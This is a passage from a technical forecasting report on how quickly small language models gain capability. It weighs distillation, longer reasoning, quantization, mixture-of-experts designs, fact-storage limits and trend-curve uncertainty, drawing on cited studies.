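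Qwen3 was also trained on twice as much text as Qwen2.5 (36 trillion tokens, up from 18 trillion). Under the formula with fixed constants, that doubling alone makes an 8-billion-parameter model as good as one with about 9 billion parameters (corrected constants) or 10 billion (original constants). Alibaba reports that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 matches the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. On a logarithmic scale, the quantity of text would then explain between a fifth and somewhat under half of the gain. The rest must come from better text, better designs and better training methods, or from text that resembles the tests. The Qwen Team did not publish experiments that separate these causes.

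The gains are uneven across subjects. Qwen3-32B scores higher than Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU-Pro (65.5 to 58.1) and on a group of programming tests (72.1 to 65.9), but lower on the older MMLU (83.6 to 86.1). This could reflect a training mixture weighted towards science, code and exercises, and also that storing facts depends more on parameter count than reasoning does.

Filtering training text stops improving small models sooner than adding model-written text does. The first pass removes the worst text, so later passes have less to remove, and each one shrinks the training set. Model-written text can keep helping with every new generation of models, because a better model can produce harder exercises and more reliable solutions. It works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. If the synthetic exercises resemble benchmark questions, though, scores rise faster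 than ability.

### Distillation

When a model trains on ordinary text, each position offers one correct next token. A teacher model offers more. After "The soup was too", it might give "hot" a probability of 50%, "salty" 20% and "thin" 5%, and the student learns from all of these numbers at once. In this form of distillation, the student usually minimises a weighted sum:

training loss = (1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × distance from the teacher's probabilities

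The weight λ runs from 0, which is ordinary training, to 1, which ignores the actual next token.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), at Apple and the University of Oxford, measured the benefit of distillation in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. Distillation beat ordinary training when a teacher already existed and the student had limited text or compute. With enough of either, ordinary training always caught up. In their experiments, distillation helped a model approach the best loss possible for its size with less text or compute, but did not lower that best loss.

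Ordinary methods catch up with distillation after less training when the student is smaller. A model with a few billion parameters and tens of trillions of training tokens may already be past that point, although that is far more text than Busbridge and colleagues used.

The savings also depend on who pays for the teacher. Under the usual approximations, the total compute is

6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

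where S stands for the student and T for the teacher. The first term is the student's own training, the middle term is the cost of running the teacher over the student's text, and the last term is the teacher's training. For a student with 7 billion parameters, a teacher with 70 billion and one trillion tokens of student text, the student's training takes 4.2 × 10^22 operations, and running the teacher takes 1.4 × 10^23. The two together would pay for ordinary training of the same student on 4.3 trillion tokens. If the developer also has to train the teacher for this one student, Busbridge and colleagues advise against distillation. It pays when the developer has the teacher anyway or uses it for many students.

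Busbridge and colleagues found that as a teacher model improves, it becomes harder for the student model to imitate, and beyond some point the student ends up worse. They call this the capacity gap. It depends on how well the two models can learn, which depends only partly on their size.

Lu and Liu found a similar pattern when they trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, using 24 different teachers. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, one with 1.7 billion parameters raised the student's test scores by 4.3%, one with 3.8 billion by 3.5%, and one with 8 billion by 2.8%. These differences are small and the tests are noisy, and the 8-billion-parameter teacher did as well as any (4.3%) when it had trained on only 30 billion tokens. But the results give no evidence that students keep improving as their teachers get stronger.

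Some of the benefit remains even when the teacher is no stronger than the student. A teacher with the same size and amount of training as the student, differing only in its random starting point, raised the scores by 1.5%. The best teacher in the 300-billion-token group was a 1.7-billion-parameter model that averaged 43.2%, compared with the student's baseline of 40.1%, so a developer who already had that teacher would use it directly.

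Both studies concern pre-training. Distillation after pre-training, in which a small model learns from a large one's worked solutions, may have larger effects. The Qwen Team writes that for its smaller models this "significantly outperforms reinforcement learning in performance and training efficiency". DeepSeek used the same approach for the 32-billion-parameter model that matched o1-mini on GPQA Diamond after 4.3 months. Forecasters have no comparable scaling law for predicting where those gains end. Developers can repeat them with each new generation of large models, as long as they have access to those models and the small model can learn from them.

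### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A model can also make up for missing parameters by computing longer before it answers. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives MMLU-Pro scores for three Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on, and others that are evidently for the mode off:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 42.3 | 58.1 |
| 4 billion | 58.0 | 70.4 |
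| 8 billion | 63.4 | 74.6 |

With reasoning, the 1.7-billion-parameter model performs as well as the 4-billion-parameter model without it. Reasoning therefore helps as much as making the model about 2.4 times larger, but it takes less computation than the larger model only if it makes answers less than 2.4 times as long. It often lengthens them far more than that, so the user saves memory but uses more time and electricity on every question.

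A model can switch from short answers to long ones only once, but training can keep improving how well it uses its reasoning. A July 2025 version of the 4-billion-parameter model scored 81.3 on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, up from 65.6 for the original version. Its score on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, rose only from 70.4 to 74.0. Reinforcement learning, one of the main methods for such improvements, strengthens whatever led to success, so it needs tasks that the model sometimes solves. Very small models solve fewer hard tasks and so have less to learn from. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies reporting that the gains from reinforcement learning shrink or level off as compute increases.

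Laber and colleagues themselves tested how far reasoning carries models of different sizes. They took five of DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and gave them simple tasks of adjustable length, such as adding up a list of n numbers. The chance of a correct answer fell with the length of the list roughly as

p(n) = p_∞ + (p_0 − p_∞) × e^(−n/ν)

where p_0 is the chance for the easiest possible task, p_∞ is the chance that remains for very long ones, and ν is the length over which performance decays. On the addition task ν was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest.

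Performance would decay in just this way if each number on the list had the same chance of causing an error that makes the final answer wrong. The figures would then imply an error rate of about 3.8% per number for the smallest model and 0.3% for the largest. Ignoring lucky guesses, the smallest model would correctly add 100 numbers about 2% of the time and the largest about 76%.

Across the family, ν grew as model size to the power of 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.85), so halving a model's size cut the length of list it could handle by about 38%. When the models succeeded, the small ones wrote about as many tokens as the large ones, so small models use less compute on the tasks they can do. But they reach their limit on shorter lists, and writing more doesn't remove the slips. These results come from artificial tasks and a single family of models from January 2025. Newer small models may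 well make fewer slips, but small differences in reliability will still matter most on long tasks.

Instead of one long attempt, a small model can make many short ones. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

One pass through a 70-billion-parameter model takes as much computation as ten passes through a 7-billion-parameter one. If the small model solves a problem 20% of the time, ten attempts give it an 89% chance of at least one correct answer. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added this effect to the scaling formula as a penalty, G/k^γ, which shrinks as the number of attempts, k, grows. They concluded that developers who expect to use many attempts should train much smaller models on much more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The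 models they trained this way beat conventional ones at equal computation. The advantage remained after tuning, though they were harder to tune than conventional models.

All of these models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. The measure also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but extra attempts help much less when the user can't recognise the right answer among them. Programmers can run automatic tests on each attempt, but few other users have such a check.

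### Mixture-of-experts designs

A mixture-of-experts model reduces the computation for each token, but not the memory. The two Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models have 128 experts in each expert layer and activate 8 of them for each token. The Qwen Team found that such models perform about as well as dense models that have five times as many active parameters and were trained on the same text.

By that rule, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 3 billion active parameters, should equal a dense model with about 15 billion. But it has to store 30 billion, so it needs twice the memory for the same quality. The ratio is nearly the same for Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 22 billion active parameters and should equal a dense model with 110 billion, but stores 235 billion. When the limit is the memory of one graphics card, this design is worse than a dense one in everything except speed. This is why the dense Qwen3.5 27B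 could outscore the larger mixture-of-experts model in its family.

The design matters most for the large models that developers are trying to match with small ones. It lets developers add far more parameters without a matching rise in computation. Early work cited by Hoffmann and colleagues suggested that the advantage fades in very large models, but they noted that this work may have understated the benefit because it used a fixed amount of training text. Alibaba's results support their doubt. Its 235-billion-parameter model beat the dense Qwen2.5-72B on all 15 tests with less than a third of the active parameters, although newer training text and methods also helped.

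When a small dense model matches a large mixture-of-experts model, much of the reduction in size may come from the switch to a dense design. For example, Qwen3.6-27B is about fifteen times smaller than the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. Under the rule of five, the older model would be equivalent to a dense model with about 85 billion parameters. The switch would then account for a factor of almost five in the reduction, leaving only about a factor of three for real progress.

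### Quantization

Forecasts for a single gaming card already assume 4 bits per parameter instead of 16. Going from 4 bits to 1 would reduce the memory the parameters need by at most another factor of four, about the gain the Densing Law predicts over seven months. It also wouldn't reduce the extra memory that long reasoning takes up.

Accuracy will probably suffer well before that point. Watts and colleagues describe the damage from any small change to a model's parameters as

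increase in loss ≈ ½ × (size of the change)² × curvature

where curvature measures how sharply the loss rises in the direction of the change. Removing one bit roughly doubles the spacing between the values a parameter can take, which doubles the rounding error and so quadruples the damage.

An example shows why 4 bits is a natural stopping place. Suppose that rounding a 20-billion-parameter model to 4 bits raises its loss by 0.01 (an assumed figure). The model then takes up 10 GB, as would a 40-billion-parameter model at 2 bits. With the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, doubling the size lowers the loss by about 0.027. But the damage from rounding rises sixteenfold, to 0.16, so the larger model is worse. It would be better only if the damage at 4 bits were below about 0.002. The sixteenfold estimate relies on an approximation that becomes unreliable for changes as large as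 those at 2 bits. Developers can also train a model with the rounding in place so that its parameters adjust, which could favor the 2-bit model.

Flatter training also helps here, though the gain is modest. The extra phase that Watts and colleagues added to OLMo-2-1B reduced the loss of ability from 4-bit rounding by 40%. If each bit changes the damage fourfold, a 40% reduction has the same effect as adding a little over a third of a bit, or about 9% of the memory used at 4 bits.

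Overtraining can also limit quantization. Watts and colleagues found, as Springer and colleagues had, that a model becomes more sensitive to changes to its parameters the longer ordinary training continues. A developer who trains on more text to get more ability from each parameter may therefore have to store each parameter more precisely.

### Gains that can continue

For a forecast, it matters whether developers can repeat a gain and which cost rises in exchange. The table sorts the methods accordingly.

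| Method | Can developers repeat the gain? | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Longer training | Yes, but each doubling of text adds less | Training compute |
| Filtering text | Mostly once | Text that could have been useful |
| Synthetic text | Yes, as newer models write better text | Running the models that write it |
| Distillation | Yes, with new teachers, if the student can follow | Training and running the teacher |
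| Longer reasoning | The switch happens once, but training can improve its use | Computation for every answer |
| Mixture of experts | Mostly once | Memory |
| Quantization | Once, from 16 bits to about 4 | Some accuracy |

The Densing Law's halving time of 3.5 months implies a 116-fold reduction in parameters over two years. Unlimited training text would contribute a factor of 1.5 to 4 for a model like Qwen3-8B. Quantization contributes nothing because it saves memory without reducing the number of parameters, and mixture-of-experts designs add stored parameters. Better text, better teacher models and better training methods would have to supply the remaining factor of roughly 30 to 80.

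Alibaba's step from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 gives a rough idea of how fast such improvements arrive. At that pace, models of a given capability would shrink 6-fold to 14-fold in two years, but part of the gain came from doubling the training text, and another doubling will help less. The comparison covers only one developer, and it leaves out reasoning, a major source of recent progress. Still, a forecaster who expects a hundredfold reduction needs to say which repeatable improvement will supply the rest.

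## Which abilities have moved into small models, and which have not?

Better training text and methods have raised some abilities of small models much faster than others. Among open models of the same size, scores on hard science questions have risen by about two percentage points a month, while scores on questions about obscure facts have risen by almost nothing. Long tasks with many steps seem to fall in between, though there is less evidence about them. A small model that matches a large one on a composite index may therefore still be a much poorer source of facts.

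### Why rules take less room than facts

A rule can cover many cases in little space. There are a million ways to add two numbers between 0 and 999, but a model that has learned to add digit by digit doesn't need to store a million answers. To recall a million people's birthdays, however, a model has to store each one, because it can't work out one person's birthday from the others. A better design or cleaner training text may help a model learn a rule with fewer parameters, but it can reduce the space needed to store the birthdays only up to a point.

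Information theory determines where that point is. Storing a fact with V equally likely values requires log₂(V) bits. Li, whose *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* test rests on this idea, gives the example of an institution's founding year, which takes about 9 bits if it could be any of about 500 years. Hints such as the country may narrow the range and save a bit or two, but the model has to store the rest.

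Training on a lot of text also pushes small models towards learning rules. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on increasing amounts of text. Each model memorised individual passages until it reached a limit. With more text, it memorised fewer specifics and relied more on general patterns. Small models trained on tens of trillions of tokens are far past that limit.

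### How many facts fit into 4 billion parameters?

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorise by training models on random strings. These contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision held no extra information. The models were tiny, with fewer than 7 million parameters.

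Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on short biographies of invented people that gave each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. These figures are a better guide to usable knowledge than the figure for random strings, because a model can draw on such facts when it answers questions.

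Both figures depend on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) follows the method of Morris and colleagues but has the models memorise random labels, and reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

The invented biographies allow a rough count of facts. Allen-Zhu and Li drew each value at random from a fixed list, so the length of the list gives the number of bits:

| Fact | Possible values | Bits |
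|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Subject of study | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |

Five facts take 46.6 bits, or about 9.3 bits each. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 4 billion parameters can store 8 billion bits, or about 860 million such facts. Other conditions give very different totals:

| Condition | Bits per parameter | Facts in 4 billion parameters |
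|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 3.6 | 1.5 billion |
| Each fact appears 1,000 times | 2 | 860 million |
| Each fact appears 100 times | 1 | 430 million |
| A fully trained model, rounded to 4 bits per parameter | 0.7 | 300 million |
| Each fact appears 100 times, among seven times as much useless text | 0.05 | 21 million |

These upper limits leave no room for grammar, reasoning or the names of the people concerned, but they are still surprisingly high. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit into 7 billion parameters. Li cites a far less optimistic estimate, that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

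The last row of the table is probably closest to ordinary training, since most web text contains few facts worth storing. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker in front of the useful passages, much as a web address identifies an encyclopedia article, the loss from useless text fell from 20-fold to 2-fold. The fact that dates can't be compressed limits how much a model of a given size can store, but small models may be well below that limit, in which case better training could still raise their recall.

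In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, rounding a model's weights to 8 bits did not reduce its capacity for facts, while rounding them to 4 bits cut it by almost two thirds. In 20 GB of graphics card memory, a 40-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would hold up to 28 billion bits of facts, and a 20-billion-parameter model at 8 bits up to 40 billion. The smaller model could therefore store more facts, although the larger one may reason better. Allen-Zhu and Li tested only one rounding method, on models filled close to their limit, so a released model with spare capacity might lose less.

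Mixture-of-experts models lose little capacity for facts compared with dense models of the same total size. A dense model stored only 1.3 times as much as a model with 32 experts, which used just 8.8% of its parameters for any one token. Facts appear to be stored in all the parameters, including those not used for a given token. Replacing a large mixture-of-experts model with a small dense one therefore greatly reduces the capacity for facts, even if the computation per token stays the same.

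### Recall of rare facts since 2023

Li's test can measure whether small models have been getting closer to the ceiling. It has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy ones. The harder ones ask, for example, when a museum or bridge opened, or for a computer scientist's field and one piece of that person's work. Li sorted the questions using six models of increasing size, from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the third tier, for instance, if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not.

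For 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li then fitted

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(N) + β₂ × months

where N is the total number of parameters and β₂ is the monthly change in accuracy at a fixed size. In this fit, doubling a model's size adds about 4.5 percentage points. If the Densing Law applied to these questions, a model of unchanged size would gain the same 4.5 points every 3.5 months, so β₂ would be about +0.0129, or 1.29 points a month. The actual value was +0.0013, a tenth of that, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to +0.0033. The data are consistent with no improvement at all and rule out the Densing Law's rate.

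Li ran the same kind of fit on scores that developers had published for other tests:

| Test | Open models in the fit | Change per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | +0.03 points |
| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | 100 | +0.13 points |
| MMLU | 30 | +0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | +0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | +1.99 points |

Scores rise faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. Leaked questions may explain some of the rise on the lower three tests, which are all public. But SimpleQA is public too, and its scores hardly moved.

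Li's choice of questions could hide some progress. Li dropped the roughly 15% of questions that a smaller model in the ladder answered and a larger one didn't, which favours questions where size decides the outcome. The flat result on SimpleQA is reassuring because nobody selected its questions this way, although a test of ten models is weak evidence.

Osman's forecast depends on which of the two rates applies. GLM-5.2 answered 72% of Li's questions correctly. On Li's fitted line, a typical model with 40 billion parameters, about the most that fits on an RTX 5090, answers about 50%. At the Densing Law's rate, small models would close the 22-point gap in about 17 months, just inside Osman's 18. At the top of the interval for the measured rate, it would take five and a half years, and at the central estimate about 14 years. By late 2027, a model on one gaming card may well match GLM-5.2 at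 programming but is very unlikely to match it at recalling facts.

### How well the result has held up

Li did this work quickly, and a coding agent ran the experiments and did the writing under his direction. Two outside researchers reran the first version, from April 2026, and found serious faults. They judged 131 of the 1,400 questions ambiguous or wrong. These included a quarter of the questions about computer scientists, because several researchers shared the same name. For another question, about the highest peak in Bangladesh, the answer marked as correct was outdated.

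They also found that the program scored answers differently from the written description. Wrong answers lost points, so a model that guessed a lot could end up with a negative score on a hard tier. The program raised such scores to zero, which helped small models most because they guess more. Correcting both faults changed the study's most widely shared claim, an estimate of the size of closed models. For GPT-5.5, the estimate fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, and they don't trust the corrected figure either.

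The finding about change over time held in every test they ran, with the monthly change staying within 0.4 points of zero. They allowed for differences between developers and between model families, left out models in reasoning mode, left out the models Li had used to sort the questions, and scored the answers both ways. Li claimed to have falsified the Densing Law, but they conclude more narrowly that it fails for rare facts, which Xiao and colleagues never meant it to cover, and that it may still hold for other abilities.

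Li has since removed 89 questions and stopped deducting points for wrong answers, so a model that declines to answer now gets the same zero as one that is wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly because it declined far more often. If newer open models are also more cautious, the trend could understate their improvement in recall. But the first version, which penalised wrong answers and so rewarded caution, also showed none, so caution probably doesn't explain much of the lack of improvement.

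The test can't show why recall has stayed flat. Small models might have no room for more facts. Judging by the capacity figures, though, it's more likely that developers have had little reason to repeat obscure facts hundreds of times, since more exercises in mathematics and programming raise the scores that buyers look at. Li's results fit this explanation. Across 78 questions, models were much more likely to answer correctly if the subject's Wikipedia page had many visitors (a correlation of 0.77). Even for well-known subjects, they gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%, presumably because most texts that mention a famous bridge don't say when it opened. A developer could probably improve recall somewhat without enlarging the model, though not double it every few months for years.

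### Common topics and rare ones

A separate study from May 2026 puts model size and the rarity of a topic into one formula. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references existed and were relevant. For 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀(P) + 0.46 × log₁₀(S) − 5.19)

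Quality runs from 0 to 1, P is evidently the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the same S-shaped function that Ho and colleagues use. The formula gives these values for climate change, with about 1.2 million works, and for preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32:

| Parameters | Climate change | Rural school dropout |
|---|---|---|
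| 4 billion | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 40 billion | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| 400 billion | 0.81 | 0.34 |

Increasing a model's parameters tenfold improves recall about as much as increasing a topic's coverage 1,600-fold. The largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues calculate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. The rounded constants above give a figure closer to 33 trillion. Both figures are far larger than any model tested.

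Small models are worse at recalling references, particularly to less famous papers. Llama 3.1 405B gave fully correct references 72% of the time, compared with 30% for the 8-billion-parameter version. The real papers that the smaller model recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the larger model. A model with one billion parameters listed nine works of political science, but eight of them were the same book with different years of publication.

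The formula explains only about 60% of the variation, and two models of the same size can differ by up to 0.23. Newer models don't have a clear advantage, though. The 2025 Qwen3 models do worse for their size than Llama models from 2024, which agrees with Li's flat trend. One of the researchers co-founded the service that checked the references. The other four compared its verdicts with human judgements and found 94% agreement and no case in which it had accepted an invented reference.

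Longer reasoning doesn't close the gap either. In Li's data, turning on reasoning mode raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs, with the largest benefit on moderately obscure questions and none on the most obscure. Reasoning can help a model retrieve a weakly stored fact, but it can't produce a date the model never stored.

### Reasoning and long tasks

Small models have gained most on short reasoning problems, but the advantage of size returns as problems get longer. Laber and colleagues, whose experiments gave the error rates for adding long lists, also tested three other tasks: checking whether brackets match, deciding whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones, and finding the element at a given position in a list. On all four tasks, larger models could handle longer problems, but each doubling of size less than doubled the length they could handle.

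As on the addition task, larger models did not reach correct answers in fewer tokens. On the position task, doubling the length of the list made correct answers 43% to 48% longer at every model size. But this comparison excludes failed attempts. On long bracket problems, the small models often gave no answer, while the larger ones resorted to something like guessing.

Evidence from released products is mixed. In July 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling Small, which has 276 billion parameters, less than a third as many as the company's earlier model, Inkling. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reports that Inkling Small scored 40 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 41 for Inkling. The smaller model scored higher on GPQA Diamond (89% to 87%) and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions (32% to 30%).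 It did worse on factual knowledge and on agent tasks, in which a model acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line.

The capacity studies would predict the weakness in factual knowledge. The weakness on agent tasks is harder to generalise, because Qwen3.5 27B scored higher than GPT-5 on such tasks when it matched GPT-5's total score. Inkling Small is also not small in the sense used here, since it needs 138 GB of memory even at 4 bits per parameter.

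Performance on agent tasks seems to depend heavily on what the developer trained the model to do, and a small model can learn routines that appear often in its training. It is less certain that a small model can handle long, unfamiliar tasks. Even GLM-5.2, a very large model, lagged further behind closed models in AISI's cyber tests when an attack took many steps, which suggests that results on short tasks overstate progress on long ones.

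### A tiny model with one skill

Narrow skills can fit into much smaller models than general ability can. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter model that solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, with two attempts at each. In these puzzles, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Training the model and producing all its answers took just over four hours on one professional graphics card.

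The model has a vocabulary of 14 symbols, ten of them colours, so it can't read a sentence. The company's researchers built the grid layout into its design and trained it only on ARC data, including the worked examples from the test puzzles but not the answers to those puzzles. It solved about 17% of the harder ARC-AGI-2. These results are the developer's own, on a public set. They are a real achievement in puzzle solving, but anyone tracking the smallest model above a fixed ARC-AGI-1 score would see an enormous fall in size unrelated to what general models can do.

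### Can search make up for missing facts?

A small model running at home may not need to store facts if it can look them up. English Wikipedia had about 4.5 billion words in early 2024, which is roughly 27 GB of plain text and fits easily on a laptop's disk. Given the right page, a model only has to find the answer and use it, and small models have been getting better at this kind of reading.

This is a good reply for simple questions, and research partly supports it. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work that found a model's own memory is reliable only for popular subjects and that retrieval is needed for the rest. They also recommend retrieval for very rare topics but did not test it. Li excluded scores achieved with search, so neither study measures how much of the gap between small and large models a search tool closes. There are several reasons to expect search not to close the gap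 completely.

The model first has to detect when it should search. When Google's smaller Gemma models failed to answer correctly on the three hardest tiers of Li's test, they gave a wrong answer 89% to 97% of the time instead of declining to answer. For the small versions of GPT-5, the figure was only 3% to 4%. It seems that training can change this behaviour, and a model that declines when unsure is well placed to search instead.

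The source may also be wrong or ambiguous. Li checked about 120 Wikidata entries on obscure subjects against the web. Founding years were right about 95% of the time, but company headquarters were right only 25% of the time, and the errors were often due to outdated entries. A search for a researcher with a common name can return someone else's work.

The model then has to read what it finds. In a simple version of this, the position task of Laber and colleagues, the answer was always in the text, but smaller models began to fail on shorter lists than larger models did. Long pages also take up memory on the graphics card, which leaves less for parameters.

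Search helps least when the user doesn't ask for the fact directly. A coding assistant with no stored knowledge of a software library may write a hundred lines of code instead of looking for the library. A medical assistant model may not search for a rare disease if it doesn't connect the symptoms to that disease. A large model has an advantage over a small one here, even with the same search tool, because it can use its stored knowledge to choose what to search for.

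Testers could measure the remaining gap between a small and a large model by giving both the same direct questions and long tasks, with and without search. If search nearly closes the gap on direct questions but not on long tasks, a forecast for a small model with search can largely ignore how many facts the model stores when it covers direct questions, but not when it covers long tasks.

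## What could flatten or speed up the trend within two years?

Test scores give little warning before a trend in model size bends. Many kinds of growth follow a logistic curve, which is almost exponential at first and then levels off below a ceiling. If y is the growing quantity, K its ceiling and r its initial growth rate, then y grows at a rate of

r × (1 − y/K)

When a quantity reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its growth rate is only 10% lower than at the start. For capability density, that would lengthen the doubling time from 3.5 months to 3.9. A different test or a few new record-setting models could easily hide such a change.

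### Two curves that agree until today

Solving the equation gives the whole curve, where y₀ is today's value and t is the time from today:

y(t) = K/(1 + (K/y₀ − 1) × e^(−rt))

Suppose two density curves start at 1 today and initially double every 3.5 months. One has no ceiling, and the other has a ceiling at ten times today's density.

| Months from today | Density without a ceiling | Density with a ceiling of 10 |
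|---|---|---|
| −24 | 0.0086 | 0.0096 |
| −12 | 0.093 | 0.102 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 5.4 |
| 24 | 116 | 9.3 |

The curves differ by at most 11% over the past two years, far less than the error in any measurement of density, but by more than twelvefold two years from now. A model that needs 100 billion parameters to reach a given score today would then need 0.9 billion on one curve and about 11 billion on the other.

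Nobody can measure the doubling time of density precisely enough to work out from a slowdown how close the ceiling is. Comparing the two versions of the Densing Law suggested that the doubling time rose from 3.3 months to between four and five in late 2024 and early 2025. If growth follows a logistic curve, that would put density at 18% to 34% of its ceiling, leaving room for a threefold to sixfold gain. But if the recent doubling time was really 3.5 months, the ceiling would be about 17 times the density at that time.

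*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports that data from the early and middle part of a logistic curve leave an extremely wide range of possible ceilings. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, adds that fitted S-curves tend to flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisy data make this worse. The slowdown may also not follow a logistic curve. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, a post on LessWrong, compares five curves with the same value and slope at an early point, of which four level off at heights between 0.5 and 2 and the fifth never levels off.

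Fits to AI data have the same problem. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, in human working time. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fitted several curves to METR's data, and the S-shaped one had the smallest error and implied a plateau in the near future. But a small error on past data is weak evidence, because curves that later diverge widely can fit the past almost equally well. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists an early-2026 fit to METR's data among failed predictions of a plateau, along with years of forecasts that solar power installation would soon level off.

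A forecaster learns more from the causes of the trend than from its shape. For example, engineers understood what ended one of the trends in computer chips.

### How chips kept improving after clock speeds stopped

In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described what happens when engineers shrink a transistor. The power it uses is roughly

power = capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency

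If a transistor's dimensions and voltage all shrink by a factor of k, its capacitance falls by the same factor and it can switch k times as fast. Its power at that faster speed is lower by a factor of k². Its area also shrinks by k², so heat per square millimetre stays the same and each generation of chips can run faster without running hotter.

This stopped working around 2005, when engineers could no longer lower the voltage much because transistors at low voltage leak too much current when they are off. By the same formula, power per transistor stays the same at a fixed voltage, so a chip with twice as many transistors per square millimetre gives off twice the heat. Manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds, which have stayed at a few gigahertz ever since, but they kept fitting more transistors onto each chip and used them for additional processor cores. Extrapolating both trends from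 2003 would have predicted transistor counts roughly correctly but badly overestimated clock speeds.

The measures of small models could diverge in the same way. The number of stored parameters needed for a given score might stop falling while better chips and software, for example, keep lowering the price of an answer. The trends in recall of rare facts and in reasoning have already diverged.

### Improvements that need a lot of training compute

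One possible cause of a bend is that improvements in training methods depend on ever larger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this at MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They trained small models with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and with the LSTM, an older design that the Transformer replaced after 2017. For each design they fitted the loss above its lowest possible value as

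L − E = A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows how much more compute the LSTM needs:

compute of LSTM ÷ compute of Transformer ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = C^0.39

The Transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in its compute, C. In the experiments, the advantage was 8-fold at a high loss and 29-fold at a lower one.

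Most other improvements gave small gains that were about the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues removed newer components one at a time, such as the way a model encodes the position of words, and found that most had saved less than half the compute. In a small model, all the tested changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains.

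They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model of 2023, and estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from switching to the Transformer and rebalancing model size and training text as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, both of which help more at larger scale. For a model trained with only 10^16 operations, total progress might be 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware.

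The 2023 figure is extrapolated almost five orders of magnitude in compute beyond the data, since the study's largest Transformer used about 2 × 10^17 operations by the usual formula. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the estimate of 3,360 could fall anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves held fixed at 10^16 operations. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Still, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) also found slow progress in small runs. Between 2019 and 2025, better public training text and model designs together reduced the compute needed at 10^19 operations by a factor of only 1.57 a year.

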